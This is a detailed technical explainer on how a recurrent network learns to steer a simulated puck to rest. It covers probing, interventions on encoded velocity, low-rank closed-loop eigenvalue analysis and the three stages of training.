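Sudden pushes to the puck distinguish the best controller from a memoryless controller that had matched it. Suppose a researcher adds δ to the velocity during the final approach. At the next step, position and velocity are both δ higher than they would have been. The best controller changes its push by −(0.618 + 1.618)·δ, or about −2.24·δ, while the memoryless controller changes its push by +0.38·δ. Pushes of random size at random times also move the puck off the line on which velocity is a multiple of position, so D is no longer close to zero.

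Comparing two runs isolates the effect of memory. The researcher adds δ to the puck's velocity at step 10 in one run, and 2δ at step 11 in an otherwise identical run. Because the controller's reaction takes two steps to affect the position, the puck is at the same place at step 12 in both runs, but its velocity differs. The odd-even controller and every memoryless controller must push it equally in both runs at that step. If the network's push differs, its output depends on how the puck reached that place.

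Ger and Barak call the effective gain an approximation. A pair of gains describes the controller exactly only if the network is linear and the combined motion of puck and network is effectively two-dimensional. An oscillating puck satisfies the second condition well, since it passes through the same position at different velocities and the two gains have distinguishable effects. If three or more slow modes vary independently, no fixed pair of gains describes the controller.

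### Changing the encoded velocity

Neither a probe nor an effective gain identifies the part of the network that makes the push depend on velocity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network designed so that a probe recovers information that has no effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites experiments that measured a property's importance to the task by erasing it from a model's internal activity. Probe accuracy was not correlated with that importance.

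Suppose that in the puck task two units both have an activity equal to the velocity, but the first has an output weight of −k2 and the second has an output weight of zero. Velocity is decodable from either unit, and the effective gain is correct. Adding δ to the first unit's activity changes the push by −k2·δ, while adding δ to the second changes only the velocity that a probe decodes from it. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a simulated network that stores a switchable setting. Disturbing the neurons that encoded the setting switched it, while disturbing neurons that only carried a redundant copy left the setting unchanged, although a readout from those neurons then gave the wrong value.

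In a network of a hundred units, many different changes to h raise a probe's answer by δ, and some of them put the network into states it would never reach by itself. A researcher can avoid such states by recording h in two episodes that pass through the same position at different velocities, then replacing h in one episode with h from the other. But the immediate change in the push then equals the difference already recorded between the episodes, so the experiment adds nothing to the behavioral evidence. It becomes informative when the researcher copies only the part of the difference in h that supposedly encodes velocity, or follows what happens on later steps.

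Those later steps are predictable for a controller whose only memory is the number r(t) = u(t) − y(t). Suppose the puck is at rest at the mark and a researcher adds δ to the stored number. At the next step, the controller estimates the velocity as δ, although the puck has not moved, and pushes with −k2·δ. It then stores a new number computed from its actual push and the puck's actual position, so its next velocity estimate is correct.

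The brief error is a misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the possibility of such errors as a requirement for representation and points out that they can explain a network's wrong outputs. Here, the misrepresented velocity explains why the controller pushes a puck that needs no push.

### Information about the belief

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It includes nonlinear relations, so it can detect information that a linear probe misses. In the noise-free puck task, however, the belief is a single point from the second observation onward, so information about the belief is just information about position and velocity, and the untrained network already has all of it. Because velocity is continuous and h determines it exactly, the mutual information between them is infinite,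 even if the previous position affects h only slightly. Any finite measured value reflects noise, rounding or the estimation method.

When the sensor is noisy, the belief also has a width. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, this width depends only on the number of observations so far, not on their values. A network that only counted steps would therefore carry information about the belief but none about the puck's motion. Experiments that measure this information in trained networks need to establish which part of the belief it concerns.

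### Freedom of coordinates

A network can represent velocity even if no single unit's activity is proportional to it. For example, one unit could store position + velocity and another position − velocity. Half the difference between the two is the velocity, so a linear probe can recover it, and suitable output weights produce the same pushes. The one-number memory r(t) also mixes position and velocity, since it equals the next velocity minus the next position.

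For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace a linear network's h with Qh, W with QWQ⁻¹, m with Qm and zᵀ with zᵀQ⁻¹, and the new network will give the same pushes in response to the same positions. No experiment on inputs and outputs can therefore distinguish the two networks, but a search for a single unit that represents velocity could succeed in one and fail in the other.

Nonlinear mixtures are possible as well. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 one-second videos of a real pendulum, whose state consists of its angle and angular velocity. They trained a network to compress short windows of video into a few numbers, so that the numbers from one window predicted those from the next. The network never received the angle or angular velocity. Using more than two numbers did not improve the prediction.

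In a plot of the two numbers, direction from the center corresponded to the pendulum's angle, and distance from the center corresponded to its angular velocity. The plot matched a polar drawing of the pendulum's states up to rotation, reflection, scaling and some local stretching. The researchers did not expect such a close match, because their training objective favors no particular coordinates: its predictive part keeps the same value under any smooth invertible transformation of the numbers. The plot comes from the best of ten training runs, judged by predictive information on test data.

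A linear probe does badly on such a plot because the distance from the center is not a weighted sum of the two coordinates. Martini and colleagues used simple probes with limited nonlinearity, so that the probes could not do the reconstruction themselves. From a single video frame, the probes recovered the angle accurately but not the angular velocity, and the error in angular velocity dropped sharply with two frames. Their network uses a fixed window of frames and controls nothing, so the study examines how a state can be encoded, not whether a controller would use it.

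### Large activity and activity that affects the output

Researchers often summarize a network's activity by its principal components, the directions in which h varies most, but these may reveal little about the push. Suppose h varies by 10 times the position along one direction and by 0.1 times the velocity along another. If position and velocity vary by similar amounts, velocity accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the variance, and a plot of the largest component would not show velocity. But output weights of −0.0618 and −16.18 along the two directions produce exactly the best controller's push, in which velocity has a larger gain than position.

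Neuroscientists call a network's dynamics aligned if the output weights point along the directions of large activity, and oblique if they are nearly at right angles to them. The push that the network outputs is the length of the output weight vector z times the length of the activity vector h times the cosine of the angle between them. If the task fixes the size of the push and the overall activity stays about the same, larger output weights mean a smaller cosine, and so more oblique dynamics. In simulated networks trained with internal noise, the size of the output weights at the start of training largely determines whether aligned or oblique dynamics develop.

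The difference affects how a network responds to disturbances. In an oblique network, a disturbance along the output weights changes the output immediately but has little lasting effect. A disturbance along the large components may barely change the output at first but then alter it from that point on. An experimenter who alters the encoded velocity and records only the next push could therefore mistake a direct effect on the output for a change in the network's memory, or miss a change that appears later.

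### The gradient of the value function as an alternative

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose that a recurrent controller's memory tracks the gradient of the value function rather than an estimate of the state. The value function V gives the lowest total future cost achievable from each state. Its gradient, called the co-state in optimal control theory, gives the rate at which that cost changes with each part of the state. Under their assumptions, the best action depends on the future only through this gradient, so a controller could track it and discard the rest of its belief about the state.

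For the puck without a force penalty, the value function follows from the derivation of the best gains:

V = position² + velocity² + 1.618·(position + velocity)²

Its gradient has the components

g1 = 5.236·position + 3.236·velocity

g2 = 3.236·position + 5.236·velocity

and these equations can be solved for the velocity:

velocity = 0.309·g2 − 0.191·g1

The gradient is therefore an invertible mixture of position and velocity. If a linear probe can recover either the state or the gradient perfectly from h, the other can be recovered perfectly too, so decoding experiments on this task cannot determine which one the network tracks. Adding a force penalty changes the coefficients, but the mixture remains invertible because V always includes at least position² + velocity². Leeftink and colleagues, who describe the two interpretations as "nested rather than opposed", prove the corresponding result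 for noisy observations in continuous time with a force penalty. In that setting, the network state can equal an invertible matrix times the Kalman filter's estimate.

The readings differ when the gradient omits part of the state. If the puck had to stop but could do so anywhere, and force were not penalized, the value function would be velocity² and its gradient (0, 2·velocity). A memory that tracked the gradient would hold no information about position, whereas a full state estimate would. The readings also differ in nonlinear systems, where the gradient can be a curved function of the state.

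Leeftink and colleagues tested a nonlinear case, the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a nerve cell with two state variables. The controller received only the voltage and had to bring the system to rest. They computed 500 optimal trajectories numerically and fitted linear probes from h to the true gradient. For comparison, they fitted a linear model from the true state to the gradient, which reached an R² of 0.870. A linear probe could not exceed that score if the memory held only the state in linear form.

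Six types of recurrent network learned from reward alone through reinforcement learning, with ten random starts for each type. Probes for the gradient reached average R² values between 0.727 and 0.909, and only one type, S6, clearly exceeded its comparison value. In all six types, the state could be decoded more accurately than the gradient.

A repeat of the training added a loss that pushed a linear readout of h toward the gradient of a second network's value estimate. Five of the six types then exceeded the comparison value, and the best reached 0.950. So the strong evidence for value gradients comes from networks trained to encode them. Even a score above the comparison value does not show that h encodes the gradient itself, because h may contain other curved functions of the state that a linear probe can combine into a good approximation. The experiment also tests only whether the gradient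 can be decoded from h, not whether altering the encoded gradient changes the network's actions.

The special loss also improved control. It raised the average reward of a simulated running robot that received no velocity readings, and of two simulated humanoids, though the S6 networks' gains on the humanoids were small. These results suggest that encoding the value gradient in memory helps a controller, but they give little reason to think that networks trained on reward alone usually learn to encode it.

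## The network and the mass analysed as one system

The tests described so far involve recording from the network or disturbing it. If the network is linear, a researcher can also calculate whether it will bring the puck to rest without running any episodes, because the weights and the puck's equations together determine how fast any motion grows or shrinks.

### The coupled matrix

The puck's next state depends on its current state and on the push, zᵀh(t). The network's next state depends on h(t) and on the position that the network receives at step t+1. That position is the current position plus the current velocity, or C A x(t) in matrix notation. Both updates are therefore linear functions of the same 102 numbers (position, velocity and a hundred activities):

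x(t+1) = A x(t) + B zᵀ h(t)

h(t+1) = m C A x(t) + W h(t)

Ger and Barak stack x on top of h and write the two lines as one multiplication by a coupled matrix P, which has four blocks:

| | from x(t) | from h(t) |
|---|---|---|
| to x(t+1) | A | B zᵀ |
| to h(t+1) | m C A | W |

The block A moves the puck when nothing pushes it. The block B zᵀ turns the activities into a push and adds it to the velocity. The block m C A feeds the next position to each unit through that unit's input weight, and W carries the network's activity forward. If either B zᵀ or m C A is zero, the feedback loop is broken, and the eigenvalues of P are those of A, both 1, together with those of W. No choice of W can then bring the puck to rest.

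When the loop is closed, the eigenvalues of P depend on all four blocks at once. Suppose the system follows a single mode, so that every quantity changes by the factor λ at each step. If the position at step t is λᵗ, the velocity is (λ − 1)λᵗ. The push equals the change in velocity, so it has to be (λ − 1)²λᵗ. The network, for its part, computes the push from the positions it has received, and zᵀWʲm is its response to a position of 1 received j steps earlier. Equating the two expressions for the push gives

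(λ − 1)² = zᵀm + zᵀWm/λ + zᵀW²m/λ² + …

The left side is the push the motion requires, and the right side is the push the network supplies. (When the series does not converge, λzᵀ(λI − W)⁻¹m replaces it, where I is the identity matrix.) Ger and Barak derive an equivalent condition as a determinant. W appears in the condition only between z and m, so the eigenvalues of W alone do not determine whether the loop is stable.

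### Why trained recurrent weights are often close to rank one

The condition becomes much simpler if W has low rank. If W has rank one, it is a column vector times a row vector, so each of its 10,000 entries is the product of one number for the receiving unit and one for the sending unit. The network then computes a single weighted sum of its units' activities and feeds it back along one direction.

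Gradient descent can change all 10,000 entries independently, so there is no obvious reason for it to produce such a matrix. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 units on three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of two input channels. After training, the researchers subtracted the starting weights from the final ones and replaced the difference, ΔW, with its best approximation of a given rank. A rank between 2 and 10, depending on the task and the starting weights, was enough to bring the loss below 5 percent of its initial value. In a linear network that only had to bring its output to a target value, rank one was enough.

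Their analysis of the linear network explains the result. Changing the weight from unit j to unit i affects the output more when unit j is more active and when unit i influences the output more strongly. While the recurrent weights are still close to zero, unit j's activity is proportional to its input weight mⱼ, and unit i's influence is proportional to its output weight zᵢ. The gradient for the weight from j to i is therefore zᵢmⱼ times a factor shared by all the recurrent weights, so the first change to W is a multiple of the rank-one matrix z mᵀ. This component grows in proportion to training time. A second component grows with the cube of training time, but the network learns the task before that component matters. The first step of this argument also holds for the puck, because in a closed loop the network's activity still affects the loss only through the output weights.

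Ger and Barak found a similar structure after closed-loop training from weak random weights. All but one of the eigenvalues of W clustered near zero, and the same pattern appeared when they penalized forceful pushing. This is good but indirect evidence for rank one. A rank-one matrix can have only zero eigenvalues, so a plot of eigenvalues could miss a second component of that kind. Singular values, which Schuessler and colleagues used, measure rank directly.

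Schuessler and colleagues' finding also concerns the change in W, ΔW, rather than W itself. With strong random starting weights, the final W has full rank, and the random part contributes to the solution. Performance dropped sharply when they shuffled the entries of the random part and kept ΔW. The required rank also depends on the task. According to *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025), a network that starts with small weights develops one outlying eigenvalue when it learns to add up its inputs, but a complex pair when it learns a damped oscillation. A real matrix of rank one cannot have a complex pair, so the oscillation needs at least rank two.

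### From 102 numbers to four

For their analysis, Ger and Barak write the recurrent weights as a product of two vectors, which they call u and v. Those letters already stand for the push and the velocity, so the weight vectors appear here in bold, W = **u** **v**ᵀ, and the push is always written u(t). The network's update becomes

h(t+1) = m·y(t+1) + **u**·(**v**ᵀh(t))

Both terms are multiples of fixed vectors. A network state that starts at zero therefore never leaves the plane spanned by m and **u**, and two coordinates, a and b, describe it completely:

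h(t) = a(t)·m + b(t)·**u**

Substituting this into the update and into the puck's equations gives a system of four numbers:

position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)

velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) + σ_zm·a(t) + σ_zu·b(t)

a(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)

b(t+1) = σ_vm·a(t) + σ_vu·b(t)

Each σ is an overlap, the inner product of the two weight vectors in its subscript, so σ_zm = zᵀm and σ_zu = zᵀ**u**. The four overlaps have separate roles:

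- σ_zm sets how the current position affects the push.
- σ_vm sets how strongly the position enters the memory b.
- σ_vu is the factor by which the memory changes from one step to the next if nothing new enters it.
- σ_zu sets how the memory affects the push.

(Ger and Barak define the two coordinates as the projections mᵀh and **u**ᵀh. These equal a and b only if m and **u** are perpendicular and have length one, but the eigenvalues they obtain are correct in any case.)

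The first and third equations have the same right-hand side, so a(t) equals the position from the first step onward, and b is the only number that the network adds to the puck's own two. The four-number system accordingly has one eigenvalue of zero, and the other three solve a cubic equation:

λ³ − (σ_vu + 2)λ² + (2σ_vu − σ_zm + 1)λ + (σ_vu·σ_zm − σ_vu − σ_zu·σ_vm) = 0

For a network of a hundred units, the remaining 99 eigenvalues of P are all zero. The cubic is easier to interpret when rearranged as

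[(λ − 1)² − σ_zm]·(λ − σ_vu) = σ_zu·σ_vm

The bracket on the left comes from proportional control, and λ − σ_vu comes from the network's memory. The right side couples them. If σ_vm is zero, the network doesn't store the position in its memory, and if σ_zu is zero, its memory doesn't affect the push. In either case the right side is zero, and the loop has the same unstable eigenvalues as a memoryless controller, 1 ± √σ_zm.

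Eliminating b gives the push in terms of quantities outside the network:

u(t) = σ_zm·y(t) + (σ_zu·σ_vm − σ_vu·σ_zm)·y(t−1) + σ_vu·u(t−1)

A linear rank-one network is thus a controller that combines the current position, the last position and its last push. Suitable overlaps can give these three terms any coefficients. The weight on the last push is σ_vu, so a network with σ_vu = 0 cannot correct its velocity estimate for that push.

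### Three constructed networks

The three networks below were built by hand, not trained, to show what the cubic implies. In each, **m** and **u** are perpendicular vectors of length one. Their entries can be spread over all hundred units, so no single unit has to represent the position or the memory.

Network A has no recurrent weights, and z = −0.05·m, so the only nonzero overlap is σ_zm = −0.05. The loop has eigenvalues 1 ± 0.224i, with absolute value 1.025. The puck therefore swings back and forth about every 29 steps, and the swings grow by a factor of about 3.4 over a 50-step episode.

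Network B has **v** = m and z = −0.6·m + 0.5·**u**. Its memory b holds the last position, and its push is

u(t) = −0.6·y(t) + 0.5·y(t−1) = −0.1·y(t) − 0.5·[y(t) − y(t−1)]

This is the earlier stable controller that uses the outdated velocity, with gains 0.1 and 0.5. Its overlaps are σ_zm = −0.6, σ_vu = 0 and σ_zu·σ_vm = 0.5. The cubic has roots 0.76 and 0.62 ± 0.52i, and the two complex roots have absolute value 0.81.

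The eigenvalues of W are all zero in both networks A and B, but only one of the two loops is stable. Even the complete matrix W does not determine whether the loop is stable. Reversing the sign of every output weight in network B leaves W unchanged, but the cubic then has a root at 1.52 and the puck runs away.

Network C computes the exact velocity, y(t) − y(t−1) + u(t−1), from the second observation onward. Matching the coefficients of the push for arbitrary gains k1 and k2 gives

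σ_zm = −(k1 + k2)

σ_vu = −k2

σ_zu·σ_vm = k2·(1 + k1 + k2)

One choice of weights that produces these overlaps is **v** = m − k2·**u** and z = −(k1 + k2)·m + k2·(1 + k1 + k2)·**u**. In the cubic, the constant term cancels, which leaves

λ·[λ² − (2 − k2)λ + (1 − k2 + k1)] = 0

The expression in brackets is the polynomial for a controller that measures both position and velocity. Network C therefore steers like that controller once it has received two positions. The extra eigenvalue of zero means an error in its stored number disappears after one step.

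The table gives network C with the best gains for the task without a force penalty, k1 = 0.618 and k2 = 1.618.

| Network | σ_zm | σ_vu | σ_zu·σ_vm | Largest eigenvalue size of W | Eigenvalue sizes from the cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, position only | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.025, 1.025, 0 |
| B, outdated velocity | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.76 |
| C, exact velocity | −2.236 | −1.618 | 5.236 | 1.618 | 0.38, 0, 0 |

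Network C, the best of the three controllers, has recurrent weights that are unstable in isolation. If it is disconnected from the puck and receives a constant position of zero, its pushes follow u(t) = −1.618·u(t−1), so they alternate in sign and grow about 123-fold in ten steps. The velocity formula includes a change in the puck's velocity from each push, and the next push counteracts that change. This is correct only when the puck is connected, and the changing positions then keep the pushes from growing.

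Network C therefore keeps the system stable only if its feedback is strong enough. Reducing all its output weights by 40 percent moves one eigenvalue of the loop to −1.05, which makes the system unstable. With network B, the system remains stable after the same reduction, or any larger one short of removing the output altogether, although the puck takes longer to settle.

Every linear network that responds to positions with the same pushes as the rank-one network must have −1.618 among the eigenvalues of W, whatever the rank of W. A designer who kept the spectral radius of W below 1, as a precaution against runaway activity, would therefore exclude the best controller for this task.

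The eigenvalues of P also provide the effective gain without a regression. If a complex pair with real part Re(λ) and absolute value |λ| dominates the motion, the puck moves as it would under full-state feedback with

k2 = 2 − 2·Re(λ)

k1 = |λ|² − 1 + k2

For network A, these formulas give the expected values, k1 = 0.05 and k2 = 0. For network B they give 0.42 and 0.76, which are unreliable because its third eigenvalue is almost as large as the pair. In Ger and Barak's trained networks, a similar calculation from eigenvectors agreed closely with the regression while the third eigenvalue was small, but deviated from it once that eigenvalue had grown.

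### Limits of the reduction

P assumes linear units, so it does not determine how far from the mark a puck steered by a hyperbolic-tangent network can start and still come to rest. Saturation would, for example, stop network C's pushes from growing after disconnection, but it would also weaken the feedback needed during large motions.

Ger and Barak add two restrictions for the analysis. They constrain W to rank one from the start, although training can change every recurrent weight in their simulations, and they fix the input weights m at random values. The stability calculation for a single checkpoint remains valid with m fixed, because the overlaps are computed from whatever values m has. Fixing m does limit learning, however, since training m would be another way to change σ_zm and σ_vm.

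Even with both restrictions in place, the four overlaps do not determine how a network will learn. Ger and Barak point out that a gradient step on the overlaps differs from a gradient step on the weights. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) derives the exact equations for low-rank networks and finds that learning also depends on other overlaps that do not affect the network's current behaviour. In the puck network, these include the squared lengths of the weight vectors. Two networks that steer identically can therefore behave differently after the next update.

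The rank of W also limits what a linear network can compute, because it sets how many numbers the network can carry from one step to the next. One number is enough in the noise-free task. With a noisy sensor, the Kalman filter carries estimates of both position and velocity, so a rank-one network cannot reproduce it.

A trained network may also rely on weak components that seem unnecessary under its training conditions. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examined networks trained on path integration, which means tracking location by adding up movements. With only the five strongest components of their recurrent weights, the networks still tracked location at training speeds, but noisily. Accurate localization required more than 224 components, and generalizing to other distributions of speed required more than 128. A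 puck network that passes a rank-one truncation test on its usual starting positions and velocities should therefore also be tested on unfamiliar ones.

Guaranteeing stability for nonlinear networks requires other methods. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) also stacks the states of system and controller, and guarantees stability for hyperbolic-tangent controllers of an inverted pendulum that receive only its angle. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extends the approach to a larger class of recurrent controllers. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) certifies the stability of a pendulum controller that receives only the angle and uses a separately built, learned observer.

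## Three stages of learning, and why velocity comes second

A researcher can compute the coupled matrix P from the weights at any checkpoint and use its eigenvalues to see how far a half-trained network is from being able to bring the puck to rest. Ger and Barak tracked these eigenvalues, the effective gain and the loss through training. The loss fell quickly while the network learned to push against the puck's displacement, then plateaued, and fell again once the combined motion of puck and network had become stable. Ger and Barak attribute the plateau to a conflict between controlling the puck early in an episode and keeping it stable later, which the network can resolve only by forming an internal estimate of velocity.

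### The experiment

The network has 100 units and steers for 50 steps from a random starting state. The input vector m and the output vector z start with random entries of variance 1/100, so each vector has a length of about 1. The recurrent weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is the weak random recurrence described earlier.

Ger and Barak train all three sets of weights by stochastic gradient descent. Each update averages the gradient over a batch of 100 episodes and multiplies it by a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient can be very large when the puck runs away, so they clip it by shrinking the vector of all 10,200 slopes to length 1 whenever it is longer. A single update therefore moves the weights by a distance of at most 0.01.

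### Stage 1: pushing against position

At the start, W is close to zero and the network is nearly a proportional controller. Its push is σ_zm times the position, and the loop has eigenvalues 1 ± √σ_zm. The starting value of σ_zm is random, with a typical size of 0.1, so about half the networks begin by pushing the puck away from the mark.

No value of σ_zm makes the loop stable, but positive values are much worse than negative ones. In 50 steps, the motion grows by a factor of about 117 at σ_zm = +0.01 and only 1.3 at −0.01. The table gives the expected loss of a linear controller without memory, averaged over a 50-step episode with Ger and Barak's starting states.

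| σ_zm | Average loss |
|---|---|
| +0.01 | about 54,000 |
| 0 | about 1,150 |
| −0.01 | 96 |
| −0.02 | 54 |
| −0.03 | 60 |
| −0.04 | 52 |
| −0.10 | 214 |

(In the actual network the units saturate, which limits the largest losses.)

The loss is high at zero because nobody pushes the puck and it drifts. With a weak pull of strength k = −σ_zm, the puck turns back, but its starting velocity v first carries it out to a distance of about v/√k. A stronger pull shortens this excursion and also makes the swings grow faster. Averaged over an episode of T steps, and ignoring the ripple from individual swings, the loss is roughly proportional to

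(e^(kT) − 1) / (k²T)

which is lowest when kT is about 1.6. For 50 steps this gives k ≈ 0.03. As T increases, the best pull shrinks toward zero, in agreement with Ger and Barak's analysis of the limit of infinitely long episodes.

They trained many networks from different starting overlaps, and all of them finished Stage 1 with a small negative σ_zm. They attribute this to the loss rising much more steeply on the positive side and to the benefit of early control in a finite episode. Their approximate formula for negative overlaps, (|λ|^(2(T+1)) − 1)/(|λ|² − 1), captures only part of this. It omits the effect of the starting state, and without that effect the loss is lowest at exactly zero overlap. The omitted part includes the loss from the puck's long first excursion when the pull is weak.

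At the end of Stage 1 the puck swings back and forth across the mark, and each swing is larger than the last. The training episode ends before the growing swings add very much to the loss.

### Stage 2: the plateau

The recurrent weights now begin to matter. In the rank-one description, the previous position affects the push through the product σ_zu·σ_vm, which this section calls μ. As long as σ_vu, the weight on the last push, is close to zero, the push is

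u(t) = σ_zm·y(t) + μ·y(t−1)

This is the controller that uses the outdated velocity, with k1 = −(σ_zm + μ) and k2 = μ, so a positive μ acts as a brake. If σ_zm stays at −0.05, the loop is stable when μ is between about 0.025 and 0.05. At 0.05, the pull toward the mark disappears.

Ger and Barak's first attempt to explain the plateau used only long-run stability. For a cubic with a complex pair λ₁ and its mirror image, and a real root λ₃, the relations between roots and coefficients give

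|λ₁|² = 1 − σ_zm + 2σ_vu − (2 + σ_vu)·λ₃ + λ₃²

They approximate the real root as

λ₃ ≈ σ_vu + μ / [(1 − σ_vu)² − σ_zm]

and write L∞ for the resulting approximate size of the dominant eigenvalue. Raised to the power T, it indicates how much the motion has grown by the end of a long episode. The approximation holds only while the memory's effect is weak. For network B in the previous section, it puts λ₃ at 0.31 instead of 0.76 and wrongly makes the loop unstable.

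When they applied gradient descent to this long-horizon loss alone, the dominant eigenvalue moved almost straight down toward the real axis. In the trained networks it zigzagged and spiralled inward. They therefore added a short-horizon loss, the expected squared position and velocity at step 3, which is proportional to

L₀ = (σ_zm + 1)² + (σ_zm + 3)² + (μ + 2σ_zm)² + (μ + 3σ_zm + 1)²

The first two terms give the effect of the starting position and the starting velocity on the position at step 3. The other two give their effect on the velocity. The blended loss is

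L_eff = α·L∞ᵀ + (1 − α)·L₀

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the long run. With α = 0 the eigenvalue climbed away from the real axis, with α = 1 it descended, and intermediate values reproduced the inward path. Ger and Barak do not derive α from the episode length, so the blend shows that two competing terms can produce the observed path but does not predict exactly where it will go.

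The slopes of the two losses show why they conflict. At σ_zm = −0.05, with no memory yet, they are:

| Quantity to reduce | Slope with respect to σ_zm | Slope with respect to μ |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon loss L₀ | +12.5 | +1.5 |
| Long-run growth \|λ₁\|² | −1 | −1.9 |

Gradient descent on the short-horizon loss lowers both σ_zm and μ, which strengthens the pull and removes the brake. Gradient descent on the long-run growth raises both. If σ_zm and μ can vary freely, the two steps move the dominant eigenvalue in nearly opposite directions, about 173 degrees apart.

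This happens because braking at first acts like a weaker pull. The puck moves little over the first few steps, so its previous position is almost the same as its current one, and a positive μ only cancels part of the pull toward the mark. Braking helps only later, when the puck is swinging and the difference between the two positions shows which way it is moving.

The two losses do not conflict everywhere. The short-horizon loss is lowest at σ_zm = −1.8 and μ = 4, not far from network C's values of −2.24 and 5.24, so good early control also needs a strong memory. But starting from small gains, increasing μ lowers the short-horizon loss only after σ_zm has passed −0.2. In a network without memory, if σ_zm reached −0.47, the best value for L₀ alone, swings would grow about 14,000-fold in 50 steps. The long-run loss therefore keeps a network with small gains from following the slope of the short-horizon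 loss.

Ger and Barak tested this account directly by training several networks from the same initial weights on episodes of different lengths. Short episodes moved the dominant eigenvalue up and long ones moved it down, as the blended loss predicts. The earlier estimate for a memoryless controller puts the changeover near 1.6/|σ_zm| steps, or about 32 steps for an overlap of −0.05. This experiment is the strongest evidence for the conflict between horizons because it changes the horizon while keeping the initial weights and the puck the same.

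### Why the loss hardly moves and then drops

Ger and Barak plot the loss on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Their theory explains the path of the eigenvalue, but the shape of the loss curve also depends on how strong a pull the network can afford. For small gains, |λ₁|² is close to 1 + k1 − k2, so the growth that limits the pull depends on the difference between the gains. If the ratio k2/k1 is fixed and the network then adjusts its output weights to the best overall strength, the same approximation as before gives a loss of about

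51·(1 − k2/k1)

for 50-step episodes. With no braking, the loss is about 51. When the velocity gain has reached a quarter of the position gain, it is still about 38, a difference that is barely visible on a plot covering several factors of ten. At half it is 26, and at nine-tenths it is 5. Steady progress in braking therefore looks like a plateau followed by a steep fall.

Becoming stable makes little immediate difference to the loss. For example, a linear network with σ_zm = −0.05, μ = 0.03 and σ_vu = 0 has just become stable. Each full oscillation takes about 44 steps, and the oscillations shrink by 22 percent over an episode. Shrinking them to a hundredth of their initial size would take more than 900 steps. The average loss is about 26, half that of the best memoryless controller. Ger and Barak's example from the end of Stage 2 also has long-lasting oscillations that eventually die out.

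### Stage 3: stronger and smoother control

Once the dominant pair has entered the unit circle, the output weights can grow without making the motion unstable. Multiplying every output weight by a factor s multiplies both gains by s, so the growth factor for small gains becomes

|λ₁|² ≈ 1 + s·(k1 − k2)

Larger output weights make the swings grow faster while k1 is larger than k2, but make them die out faster when k2 is larger. The network can then use much stronger pushes, and the loss can fall from tens to a small fraction of one. The best controller that receives only position would reach an average loss of about 0.27. The approximation fails as the gains become large, and strong braking eventually overcorrects.

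Ger and Barak compare this with the theory of Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), who analysed linear recurrent networks that learn to integrate an input. In those networks, too, the weights first align with the directions that matter for the task and then grow. In the puck task, the growth comes later, after the recurrent weights have changed enough to support braking.

By the end of Stage 3, the puck moves quickly to the mark without oscillating. The complex pair of eigenvalues has moved further inward, and the third eigenvalue, which is real, has grown until it also affects the motion. The two effective gains are still a good approximation because the third mode's motion is strongly correlated with that of the other two.

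Ger and Barak reproduced this stage by applying gradient descent directly to the four overlaps, starting from their values at the end of Stage 2. The resulting loss curves closely matched those of the full networks, with and without a penalty on force. They also divided each episode's loss into an early and a late part and measured how each changed between epochs. When one part improved, the other often got worse. This fits their account of competing horizons, but an optimiser that repeatedly overshoots can produce the same pattern.

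### Zigzags and the choice of optimiser

During Stage 2, σ_zm alternates between more and less negative values. A more negative value improves the early steps of the episode and makes the later ones diverge, while a less negative value does the reverse. The component of the gradient that changes σ_zm switches sign repeatedly, and the dominant eigenvalues jump back and forth with it.

Ger and Barak argue that a structured conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, rather than ill-conditioning, causes the zigzags here. They acknowledge that zigzags are familiar from ill-conditioned problems, in which the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. In those problems, gradient descent overshoots back and forth across a narrow valley while moving slowly along its floor.

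The two explanations are compatible, and both seem to be needed. The conflict between horizons creates a narrow valley in the loss, and large steps make the network bounce across it. At a learning rate of 0.01, unclipped gradient descent overshoots by more at each update in any direction where the curvature exceeds 200. For a linear controller without memory, the curvature along the direction that changes σ_zm is in the hundreds of thousands near the best values. Clipping keeps the weights from diverging, but an update can still change σ_zm by about 0.014, which is more than half the width of the low-loss range from −0.02 to −0.045.

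The optimiser comparison supports this reading. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that sets the size of each step using running averages of each weight's gradient and its square. Gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel in the first average, while small but consistent ones accumulate. With Adam, the zigzag disappeared and the networks converged smoothly through Stage 2. Plateaus could still occur, but they were typically shorter or appeared only after some tuning of the training parameters. Ger and Barak saw plateaus more readily in harder tasks.

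Adam minimizes the same loss, so the conflict between horizons cannot alone determine how long the plateau lasts. In the main experiment, its length also depends on the use of plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and clipping. A network trained with a biological learning rule or a different optimizer might go through the same stages at a very different pace.

### Position first, velocity second

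Although the network learns to use position first, velocity is more useful for this loss if a controller can use only one of them. A controller that waited one step to determine the velocity and then stopped the puck wherever it was would have an average loss of about 7, compared with 52 for the best memoryless pull toward the mark. Braking alone would never bring the puck to the mark, but it would prevent the long excursions that account for most of the loss.

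The network learns to use position first because each unit receives it directly, so changing the input or output weights is enough to turn it into a useful push. Velocity comes second because the network has to combine the current position and an earlier one with weights of opposite sign, and the earlier one reaches the output only through the recurrent weights.

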